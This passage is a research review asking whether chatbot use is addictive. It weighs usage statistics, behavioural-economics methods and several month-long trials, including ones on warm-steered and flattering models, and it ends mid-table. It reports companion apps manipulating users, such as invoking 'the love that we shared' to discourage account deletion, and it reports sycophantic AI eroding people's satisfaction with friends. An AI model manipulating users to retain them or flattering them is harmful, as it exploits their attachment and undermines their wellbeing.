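People can rely on different people for different parts of attachment. In *Attachment networks in young adults*, friends had the highest average scores for company (11.3) and comfort (10.1), partners for separation protest (7.8), and mothers for being a secure base (9.7). A chatbot might likewise serve some of these functions and not others. According to the review *Human-AI attachment*, some researchers would call a bond with an AI attachment only if it met the same standard as attachment to a person, including significant distress at separation.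 By that standard, distress at losing a chatbot is part of being attached to it and can be explained without addiction.

One study covered by *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* blurs the distinction between attachment and addiction by defining AI addiction as excessive attachment to an AI system together with difficulty in stopping. But attachment alone is not clearly bad for people. Lakhan describes a new attachment scale, tested on 1,259 people, on which higher scores went with more social anxiety but also with more positive feelings and greater satisfaction with life. Loneliness was related only to using AI in place of human contact.

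De Freitas similarly distinguishes secure from dysfunctional attachment. He thinks an AI companion that responds inconsistently may cause anxiety, according to D3 at Harvard. If he is right, companies that repeatedly change a companion's personality could be causing some of the clinging that looks like addiction.

Three of the four functions do little to distinguish attachment from addiction. Smokers also keep their cigarettes close, become distressed without them and reach for one when upset. The fourth function, the secure base, is more useful because a good attachment helps people do other things, while an addiction displaces those things. Lakhan considers the evidence that AI can serve as a secure base tentative. The Korean patient who practised with a chatbot and then opened up to a psychiatrist seems to have used it that way, whereas the patients who talked to one for most of the day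 probably did not. To tell such people apart, a clinician could ask what they now do, or no longer do, when the chatbot is switched off.

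## Usage records and choices between AI and money

AI companies have the most detailed evidence of how people use chatbots, because they can see every message, when the user sent it, and often many months of a person's history. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, and they include people who would never answer a survey or post on Reddit. But they contain little information about what happens after the user closes the app.

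### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed more than 3 million conversations without reading them. They had a language model apply 25 tests. It used five broad tests to check for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence and problematic use. If any of these was positive, it applied narrower tests, such as whether the user expressed affection or ChatGPT used a pet name like "honey". The researchers had checked the tests against only a small set of examples and expected some mistakes.

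The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They counted anyone who ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on any day as a "power user" from then on, and compared this group with a random sample of voice users. In a separate set of about 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotion appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice chats as in text, so both groups were probably more emotional than ChatGPT users in general.

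The power users showed more signs of emotion than the comparison group on every test, and more than twice as many on some. But among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority showed most of the signs in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations. Only the top tenth of users showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Someone can therefore be among the heaviest users of a talking chatbot without treating it as a companion.

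The team also received 4,076 replies to a survey, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users and other respondents gave broadly similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. The researchers could compare about 400 people's answers with their conversations, and those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of emotion in those conversations. This suggests that the tests detect something real. But the survey mainly asked whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, so it is better evidence about emotional dependence than about compulsive use.

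If chatbots drew people in as drugs can, one might expect conversations to become more emotional over time. Phang and colleagues looked for this trend in the power users who had been active on at least 14 days. Signs of emotion stayed level or became less common for most of them but increased for a minority. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as a divorce, had caused the increases. The declines are hard to interpret too, because people joined the group on one of their heaviest days of use. That day may also have been unusually emotional, so some would have calmed down anyway.

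### More than a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, across ChatGPT, about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week and 0.03 per cent of messages showed possible signs of "heightened levels of emotional attachment". These signs included an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

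ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth*, and about 800 million by October. This means that 0.15 per cent of weekly users is between 1.05 and 1.2 million people. Even these users seem to use ChatGPT mostly for other things. If they sent as many messages as the average user, at most one in five of their messages showed signs of attachment, and if they sent more, the share was lower.

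OpenAI acknowledges that a few false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate, as with questionnaires about rare problems. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, about two-thirds of the users it flagged would be false alarms. The system could also miss people whose attachment doesn't show in what they write. A weekly figure understates how many people are affected over a year, unless the same people show signs every week.

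The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the 0.15 per cent figure as evidence that some users have developed, or are at risk of, "pathological emotional dependence", a stronger description than OpenAI's own. OpenAI separately estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT by August 2026. Applying the 0.15 per cent figure to that total would be unreliable, because OpenAI has changed its models and withdrawn GPT-4o, to which some users were especially attached.

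Using a broader measure, Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9 per cent of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, involved emotional or personal needs, including requests for advice about relationships. Companionship and role-play together accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. These are shares of conversations rather than people, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figure.

### What people mostly use chatbots for

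Most use of general-purpose chatbots is practical. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined OpenAI's data on a million messages a month from adults with personal accounts. In September 2026, 28.1 per cent of the messages asked for practical advice, 21.4 per cent for help with writing and 8.8 per cent for images or other media. Only 4.6 per cent involved programming, maths or data analysis, but the data exclude OpenAI's coding agent and business accounts.

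Averages like these can hide a small group with a serious problem, and they may not describe children. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) studied what 3,363 young Americans typed into AI apps over nine months. Their parents had installed monitoring software with a keyboard that recorded the text. Half of the children used the apps on four days or fewer, but one used them on 247 days. On a typical day of use they sent 6 messages, but the average was 45 because a few sent hundreds or thousands.

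The researchers counted each day that a child used a particular app. On 62 per cent of these days, the child used it as a tool, such as for homework. Sexual role-play and violent themes each appeared on 15 per cent, and a day could fall into several categories. Children typed the most words on days with violent content, followed by days with sexual role-play. This fits the accounts on Reddit of people absorbed in role-play, but acting out a story takes more typing than asking for help with an equation.

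### What hours of use leave out

Hours and message counts can't distinguish compulsive use from useful work, because they don't record whether the person wanted to stop. Changes in one person's use over time are more informative, though still ambiguous. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the longer people have had ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the broader the range of tasks they use it for. The broader range makes the increase look less like tolerance. A steady rise in one activity, such as romantic role-play, would be more worrying. Milton and colleagues found that the young adults who called themselves dependent typically said their use had "increased a lot", while the others said it had "increased a little". The researchers suggest that frequency and change over time may be better indicators of dependence than session length. But most of those young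 adults were describing reliance on AI for tasks.

Night-time use is another possible sign, and Nagata and colleagues recommend recording when adolescents use AI, including at bedtime. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* reports a small trial in which students averaged about 18 interactions with a mental health chatbot between 10 p.m. and 9 a.m., and fewer than 5 during the rest of the day. Yet they spent only about nine minutes a week in the app. People may want support at night because they feel worst then and nobody else is awake. Late use would be stronger evidence of a problem if it regularly cut into sleep before work or school.

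*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the records of people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who already wanted to talk for hours may have been more likely to become romantic.

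The best evidence of compulsion would be failed attempts to stop. A company could count how often people delete an account and open another, or cancel a subscription and renew it within days. None of the studies described here did this, and some could not have. The OpenAI data that Rijo analysed exclude people who deleted their accounts, many of whom were probably trying to quit. Maheux and colleagues could not distinguish a day without AI from a day when the child had switched off the special keyboard.

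Someone may delete a chatbot app in irritation and need it for work a week later, so returning isn't always a relapse. The company may also influence a user's decision. Shen and colleagues quote a user who complained that an app tried to stop people deleting their accounts by mentioning "the love that we shared". If many users change their minds after seeing such a message, it may be influencing them much as Jessie's manipulative goodbyes did.

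A more direct method would be to let people set their own limits and see whether they keep to them. In a 2022 study, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave people a way to limit their future smartphone screen time. Use fell substantially, which suggests that people had been using their phones more than they wanted to. For chatbots, the most revealing records would come from people who set a 30-minute limit, repeatedly overrode it, and set it again the next morning.

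### How to measure a drug's pull

Behavioural economists study addiction through the choices people make. In the multiple-choice procedure, which Roland Griffiths and colleagues introduced in 1993, a person makes a series of choices between a drug and increasing sums of money. If a smoker chooses a cigarette over $1 and $2 but takes the money at $5, then $5 is the crossover point. A higher crossover point means that the person values the drug more. To encourage honest answers, researchers can pick one of the choices at random and give the person what they chose.

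Another method measures demand. Researchers ask, for example, how many drinks a person would buy in an evening at a range of prices. They can then calculate the price elasticity of demand:

elasticity = percentage change in amount bought / percentage change in price

In rich countries, a 10 per cent rise in the price of cigarettes typically reduces smoking by about 4 per cent, which gives an elasticity of −0.4. Economists call demand inelastic when this figure is between 0 and −1. Addiction can make demand inelastic, as in Redish's simulations of drug users, but so can need, as when diabetics keep buying insulin after its price rises.

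Timing also affects choices, because people value a reward less if they have to wait for it. A common formula for this is:

present value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

The larger k is, the more impatient the person. Smokers and people with drug addictions tend to have higher values of k than others. The formula can explain why people break their resolutions. Suppose a late-night chat is worth 10 to someone, feeling rested the next day is worth 15, and k is 1 per day. Two days before the chat, it is worth 10/3, or about 3.3, and feeling rested is worth 15/4, or about 3.8, so the person plans to go to bed. But when the night comes, the chat is worth 10 and feeling rested only 7.5, so the person stays up.

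### Students in Bogotá choose between AI and money

In *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence*, Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrio and colleagues (2025) applied the multiple-choice procedure to AI. They surveyed 420 university students in Bogotá who used AI tools frequently. The students made hypothetical choices between keeping their AI tools and receiving money for going without them for one, two or four weeks. The amounts ranged from 10,000 Colombian pesos (about $2.41) to 100,000 pesos (about $24), payable either immediately or after three months.

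| Time without AI | Average crossover point, money now | Average crossover point, money in three months |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 3,476 pesos | 2,405 pesos |
| Two weeks | 2,381 pesos | 2,119 pesos |
| Four weeks | 1,667 pesos | 1,595 pesos |

Every average in the table is below 10,000 pesos, the smallest sum on offer, so most students seem to have taken the money at the first opportunity. Isbulan and colleagues cite the study as showing that AI had a "higher relative reinforcing value compared to monetary rewards" under some conditions, but these numbers do not support that.

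The published averages and standard deviations exactly match those of a group in which every student scored either 0 or 10,000 pesos. On the most natural reading, 146 of the 420 students, or 35 per cent, preferred a week of AI to an immediate $2.41. When the choice was between keeping AI and giving it up for four weeks in return for a delayed payment, only 16 per cent kept it. The larger sums apparently had no effect on the scores, so either nobody turned down 25,000 pesos or the analysis included only the first choice in each series.

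Oddly, the students also wanted less money for giving up AI for longer. The longer people give up something valuable, the more money they should want. Robayo-Pinzon and colleagues suggest that students value AI for its immediate usefulness and care less about losing it later. But a four-week ban includes the same first week as a one-week ban, so students should want at least as much money for it. The suggestion also doesn't explain why students were more willing to give up AI for money in three months than for the same money now. They may have been confused by the questions or given little thought to imaginary payments.

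Students who scored higher on a 32-question scale of AI dependence did not have higher crossover points either (the correlation was −0.05). The average score was 64 out of a possible range of 32 to 160, so few students can have been severely dependent, and the study may have had little chance of detecting a link.

Another question came closer to measuring demand by asking what personal information students would give up for a year of premium access to their favourite chatbot. Fewer students were willing to share more sensitive information. About 66 per cent would share details such as their email address and phone number, but only 17 per cent would share their browsing and device data, and 12 per cent a scan of their face or iris.

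### Would people also refuse money for a search engine?

Even if the students had turned down large sums, that would not have shown they were addicted. In a 2019 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers used online choices to estimate how much Americans would need to be paid to give up digital services for a year. The median was about $17,500 for search engines, $8,400 for email, $3,600 for digital maps and $320 for social media. If these amounts measured addiction, search engines would be more than 50 times as addictive as social media.

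People want a lot of money to give up a tool that saves them time or that they need for work. A student with an essay due on Friday might sensibly refuse $20 to go without ChatGPT that week, but accept it during the holidays. To isolate anything specific to AI, researchers would need to offer the same people real money to give up a chatbot, a search engine and a favourite game. They would also need to separate chatbot use for work from use for companionship.

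Researchers could also check whether people's choices change as the formula for delayed rewards predicts. They could ask people who were trying to cut down on late-night role-play how much money they would accept to stay off the app that night, first at lunchtime and again at 11 p.m. Someone who would accept $5 at lunchtime but refuse $20 at 11 p.m. would be acting against their earlier plan. A programmer who needed an AI tool to finish a job would probably ask for about the same amount both times.

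## Trials that gave people a chatbot for a month

Surveys and usage records can rarely show whether chatbots make people lonelier and more anxious or whether lonely, anxious people turn to chatbots. Researchers can better test whether chatbots have these effects by randomly assigning people to different chatbots, because any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the chatbot.

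Four trials of this kind have lasted three or four weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), the most relevant to the comparison with drugs, tested whether people can come to want a chatbot more while liking it less, as Robinson and Berridge believe happens with drugs.

### Turning a model's warmth up and down

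Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers wanted to change these numbers in a way that would make the model warmer, so they collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that tried to build a relationship with the user with one that avoided doing so. They then trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector, so that adding it to the activations made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

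During a conversation, they could set the model's warmth with a single number, λ (lambda):

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The trial used five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1). At +1, the model joked, expressed feelings, talked about itself and claimed to have had experiences. At −1 it was formal and impersonal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The trial mainly compared the two positive settings (warm models) with the two negative ones (cold models).

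The researchers steered the model instead of simply instructing it to be friendly, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. In tests, simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation. Models following written instructions moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of warmth, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25.

As a side effect, the steering vector made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 per cent at a setting of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. People with warm models therefore probably received more agreement as well as more friendliness, so the trial can't show which affected them.

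### Four weeks of weekday conversations

The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults representative of the UK population in age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 stayed to the end. Participants talked to the same model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss emotional and personal matters or debate UK policy, and randomized whether the model would remember earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session with a model and answered more questions roughly a month later.

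| What people rated, from 0 to 100 | Warm models minus cold models | Trend over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Fell with warm models, rose with cold ones |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | The two stayed about equal |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, slightly faster with warm models |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, slightly faster with warm models |
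| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

In the first conversation, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Slightly more than half of that change came from people finding the cold models more engaging. Ratings of the warm models fell by only about 3 points over the month, so people did not tire of them.

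Companies usually train chatbots on people's choices between replies in a single sitting. The shrinking advantage suggests that such choices exaggerate how much people will value a friendly manner after a month. People also preferred the model set at 0.5 to the warmer one set at 1. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama set at 0.28, so ordinary chatbots are already fairly close to the most appealing level.

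People in this trial did not find a model more engaging or likeable when it remembered them, although Yankouskaya and colleagues had suggested that ChatGPT's memory might foster dependence. Participants did notice the memory, rating it at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the models without the feature.

After four weeks, the chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference to people's emotional health or to their social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others. People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people in the single-session study, so discussing emotional matters may have done them no harm and only helped them less than debating policy would have.

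At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down. People could say goodbye to their AI or leave at once. Their pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. After a month of conversations, 44 per cent said goodbye, compared with about 28 per cent after a single session. Kirk and colleagues describe the month-long group as twice as likely to say goodbye, but this compares the odds (44 to 56 against 28 to 72). The percentage was about 1.6 times as high.

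People who said goodbye also reported much more sadness than those who left without doing so (66 points against 36), so the choice seems to partly reflect attachment. But people with warm models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest model, some perhaps out of politeness or curiosity. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16 per cent felt more negative about it afterwards.

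### Sadder to stop, but less keen

For each participant, the researchers then fitted one straight line to the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and another to the weekly ratings of sadness when the conversations ended. They treated the first line as a measure of liking and the second as a measure of wanting, and sorted people by whether each line rose or fell.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
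|---|---|---|
| Sadness rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Sadness fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the 23.0 per cent whose sadness rose while their liking fell as showing signals of "dependency formation". To find out whether warm models made this pattern more common, they calculated the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

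For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. When people had both a warm model and emotional conversations, instead of a cold model and political ones, there was one more case for every 11 people.

These figures suggest that roughly 25 per cent of people with warm models showed the pattern, compared with about 21 per cent of those with cold ones. In the comparison that combined warmth with emotional topics, the shares were about 27 and 18 per cent. Most people who showed this supposed sign of dependence would therefore have shown it even with a chatbot that avoided forming a relationship.

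### Does this look like early dependence?

The claim depends heavily on what the sadness question measured. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Robinson and Berridge's "wanting" is closer to an urge to open the app. Someone can be sad that a television series has ended, even if the last season was the weakest, without feeling any urge to watch it again.

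The timing adds to the doubt, because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations. If someone rates their sadness at 40 for three weeks and at 50 on the last Friday, a straight line fitted to the four answers rises by 3 points a week. That person counts as wanting the AI more and more, although their rating didn't change until the last day. A single jump of about 6 points at the end could produce the trial's average rise of 1.9 points a week. The approaching loss of the conversations explains such a jump at least as well as a growing desire for the AI does.

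Chance will also put some people in every group. Even if a person's feelings did not change, small variations in their answers would make each line slope slightly up or down. If the two lines were unrelated and each was equally likely to rise or fall, a quarter of people would end up in each group.

The published percentages allow a fairer test of whether wanting and liking diverged. Sadness rose for 68.2 per cent of people, and liking fell for 41.1 per cent. If the two trends were unrelated, 28 per cent of people would show both (0.682 × 0.411), but only 23 per cent did. Liking and sadness therefore tended to rise or fall together, as they would if people missed the AI because they enjoyed it. The trial does not show that people generally came to want the AI more as they liked it less.

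Chance explains the difference between warm and cold models less well, because random variation should affect both groups about equally. But the evidence for that difference is not strong. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, and got a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would have given about 0.05, the usual cutoff for significance. The difference also follows partly from the averages. Ratings of the warm models fell over the month while ratings of the cold ones rose, so more people with warm models were bound to show a downward trend in liking, whatever happened to their sadness. The evidence for warmth combined with emotional topics is stronger, with a p-value of 0.002.

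One question in the trial came closer to measuring wanting, because it asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions. The researchers combined this question with one about using the AI's information or advice, and called the result reliance. In the first week, reliance was 7 points higher for people who discussed emotional matters than for people who debated policy. In the fourth week, it was 10 points higher. This could reflect a growing desire for the AI, but it could also reflect that people have more opportunity to act on advice about a quarrel with their sister than on an argument about tax policy.

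Participants used the AI for only 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes in total, over twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes each. That is less than the invented student with the companion chatbot would spend in two nights. The researchers also paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, so turning up every day was not a sign that they wanted to use the AI. Because the researchers set the schedule, the trial could not test whether people left to themselves would use it more and more.

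Another weakness of comparing goodbyes after one session with goodbyes after a month is that the researchers recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to the two studies. People who agree to talk to an AI every weekday for a month, and then do it, may already like chatbots more than people who sign up for one session.

Kirk and colleagues accept that their results differ from drug addiction in important ways. Larger doses of a drug usually produce stronger dependence, whereas the warmest model in the trial produced less attachment than the moderately warm one. The comparison is slightly odd because warmth is a quality of the conversation, not an amount. To find out whether chatbots have a dose effect like a drug's, researchers would need to vary how long people talk. Kirk and colleagues also point out that severe dependence involves pursuing something despite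 harm, and that they found no benefit from AI companionship but no clear damage either. They think it more likely that heavy use would crowd out healthier activities.

Only the randomised comparisons between warm and cold models hold up against these objections. Making a chatbot warmer left people sadder to stop using it and more interested in AI companionship, but did not make it more helpful or improve their health. In the single-session study, warmth had no significant effect on interest in companionship a month later, which suggests that repeated conversations matter. These results are good evidence that a company can increase emotional attachment by changing a chatbot's manner, but weak evidence that anyone in the trial was becoming addicted.

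### Voice, text and time spent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to typed conversations, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned each person to impersonal topics, personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for) or topics of their own choice.

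The researchers measured emotional dependence with the "craving" questions from a questionnaire about dependence on other people, which they reworded to refer to a chatbot. These questions are about needing someone and being distressed when apart from them, which is closer to emotional dependence than to craving a drug. The researchers measured problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale.

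People who used either voice ended the month with slightly lower dependence than people who typed. The difference was 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the expressive one, on a scale from 1 to 5. People given personal topics scored 0.06 points lower on dependence than people who chose their own, but were slightly lonelier. The differences in problematic use were smaller, at 0.03 or 0.04 points.

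Even these small effects are less certain than is usual for a randomised trial, because the researchers adjusted them for how long each person used ChatGPT. People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, while people who typed averaged 4.4 minutes. Adjusting for time in effect compares typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen typists, who could look more dependent even if typing had no effect on them. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so their baseline already included any effect of that week.

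Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial, only 981 completed it and met the researchers' conditions, which excluded anyone who missed three days in a row or sent very few messages. The results may therefore leave out many of the people who found ChatGPT easiest to stop using.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. Each standard deviation of extra daily time went with a dependence score 0.10 points higher. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the first five minutes, so the experiment did not test the effect of spending more time. Someone who is growing attached to a chatbot will probably talk to it for longer, and so might someone whose friends are away that month. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's earlier scores, which helps, but only a trial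 that assigned people to different amounts of time could show that longer use causes dependence.

The time records provide some evidence against escalation. Participants could talk for as long as they liked, but they averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the average hardly changed over the four weeks. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. The researchers paid participants $100, and most seem to have done what was required and then stopped.

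Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the trial as a whole. The season or the holidays could have caused both changes, and this is hard to check because every group used ChatGPT. The next trial included a group without a chatbot, which helps to separate the chatbot's effects from those of the time of year.

### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants took screenshots as proof. At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

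With about 78 people in each group at the end, the trial would probably have missed any effect smaller than roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so it is evidence against only large effects on the average person. After one and two weeks, the Replika users reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to than the players did (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a 5-point scale). The difference was no longer significant by the third week.

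Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked whether people had carried on without being paid. Of the 65 Replika users who replied, 14 (22 per cent) had used it again after the trial, and 6 were still using it. Of the 65 players who replied, 40 (62 per cent) had carried on playing, and 26 were still doing so. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites this result as complicating the view that AI companions are inherently addictive.

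That seems right, particularly as this trial came closest to letting people show what they wanted to do. But a substance that most people abandon after three weeks of daily use can still be addictive for a few. If 2 per cent of people were prone to compulsive use of companion chatbots, a group of 65 would have about a 27 per cent chance of including none of them. The players' persistence does not make Wordle addictive either, because it offers one puzzle a day that takes a few minutes, and a person can play it every morning for years without losing control.

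Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly good ones. The researchers did not vary how humanlike the chatbot was, so people who felt it had helped them may have come to see it as more humanlike as a result.

### Three weeks of flattery

Flattery might affect people's relationships without making them use a chatbot compulsively. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in a representative sample of US adults, with 1,364 people in the analysis. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a flattering AI that supported their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. All three AIs were GPT-4o with different instructions.

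People in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the person was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery could do the most damage there.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their AI and from close friends and family. They still preferred people, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. Users of the flattering AI did not spend less time with others, but they were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral AI.

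Both differences are about 0.2 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the user of the flattering AI would be the less satisfied one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if flattery made no difference. The effect on any one person is therefore small, though it could matter if hundreds of millions of people use such chatbots.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that a flattering AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI led participants to expect that feeling understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about their problem enough. A chatbot could plausibly displace friends in this way even if people don't crave it.

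Another 500 people tried all three versions briefly, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, rather than that its advice was more useful. A preference formed after brief use may not last, as in the trial of warm models. But in the three-week trial, compared with users of the neutral AI, users of the flattering one continued to rate it as more helpful and felt better after talking to it.

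### Where the trials agree

In all four trials, a few minutes of conversation a day did not, on average, transform people's social lives or mental health within a month. The results also suggest that a chatbot's manner affects attachment more than well-being. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased sadness at parting but did not affect health. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery made AI more appealing as a source of advice but did not improve people's general mood.

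The trials differ on whether people feel better understood over time. In the UK trial, participants felt less connected and less understood as the month went on, and the decline was slightly faster with warm models. In the American trial of flattery, people felt increasingly understood, especially by the flattering AI. The results may differ because the trials used different chatbots and involved different conversations, with half of the UK participants debating policy. People may also tire of a chatbot's jokes and invented feelings sooner than they tire of its agreement.

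The trials also seem to conflict about warmth, because the expressive voice in the MIT and OpenAI trial was associated with less dependence than plain text. But an expressive voice is different from a chatbot that tries to become the user's friend, and the text version was in some ways warmer. A program classified 47 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as empathetic in typed conversations, compared with 43 per cent with the expressive voice and 29 per cent with the neutral voice.

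None of these trials is a strong test of whether chatbots can be addictive. If researchers gave a thousand adults half a glass of wine every weekday for a month, few if any would become alcoholics, but that would not show that alcohol is safe for everyone. Averages can also hide rare harm. Suppose one in 200 people in the UK trial, or ten people, had become seriously dependent, and the emotional health of each had worsened by one standard deviation. The group's average would have worsened by only 0.005 standard deviations, far too little to detect.

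## Trials that took AI away

People who depend on a drug may feel well while they can get it, so their dependence often becomes obvious only when the supply stops. Taking AI away from daily users therefore tests the comparison with drugs more directly than giving people a chatbot for a month.

If everyday users are dependent in the way drug users are, stopping should cause craving and a temporary low mood, and many should return to AI sooner than they meant to. Random assignment is important here too, because people who quit by choice often do so at a bad time, such as the week after failing an exam, and might have felt low anyway.

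### The usual course of drug withdrawal

*Effects of a 7-Day Pornography Abstinence Period on Withdrawal-Related Symptoms* used a week-long trial because withdrawal from most drugs begins and peaks within seven days. The table gives the typical course of withdrawal for heavy users who stop suddenly.

| Drug | First symptoms | Worst point | Usual length | Main physical danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
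| Nicotine | Within a day | First week | Two to four weeks | Little |
| Alcohol | 6 to 24 hours | Second or third day | Up to ten days | Seizures and delirium |
| Heroin | 8 to 24 hours | Second or third day | Four to ten days | Dehydration, and overdose after a relapse |

Smokers who stop become irritable, restless, anxious and hungry, and find it hard to concentrate. When heavy drinkers stop, they sweat, shake and lie awake. Some have seizures, mostly in the first two days, and a small minority develop delirium tremens, a state of confusion and hallucinations with a racing heart. A few per cent of those patients die even with treatment. People coming off heroin feel as if they have severe flu. Withdrawal rarely kills them, but their tolerance falls within weeks, so anyone who relapses and takes their old dose may die of an overdose.

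Relapse also tends to come early. In 2004 John Hughes and colleagues reviewed studies of smokers who tried to quit without treatment. Most relapsed within eight days, and only 3 to 5 per cent were still abstinent 6 to 12 months later.

Quitting ChatGPT doesn't risk causing a seizure, as quitting some drugs does, so the fairer comparison is with the psychological symptoms of withdrawal. *Diagnostic Criteria for Problematic Internet Use among U.S. University Students* explains that, for gambling and gaming, DSM-5 counts feeling restless, irritable or sad when cutting down as a symptom. In that study, 44.5 per cent of participants recalled feeling restless, moody, depressed or irritable when they tried to use the internet less. In a study by Shen and colleagues, some Reddit users described similar feelings about chatbots. Experiments can better show when such feelings begin and whether they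 pass.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In the most direct experiment on AI, a team led from Stanford paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, November 2026). The team recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least a month, used it for at least 15 minutes a day, and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to go without for one day. The single day off made it harder for the comparison group to guess what the researchers were testing.

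A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices, such as a phone. Someone could still have used a rival app on a phone, and the researchers would have known only if that person admitted it. People who kept to the two-week break earned an extra $80, and those who kept to the one-day break earned $5.71.

Most participants (84.4 per cent) used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of conversation topics.

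| Outcome during the two weeks | Two-week group compared with one-day group, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
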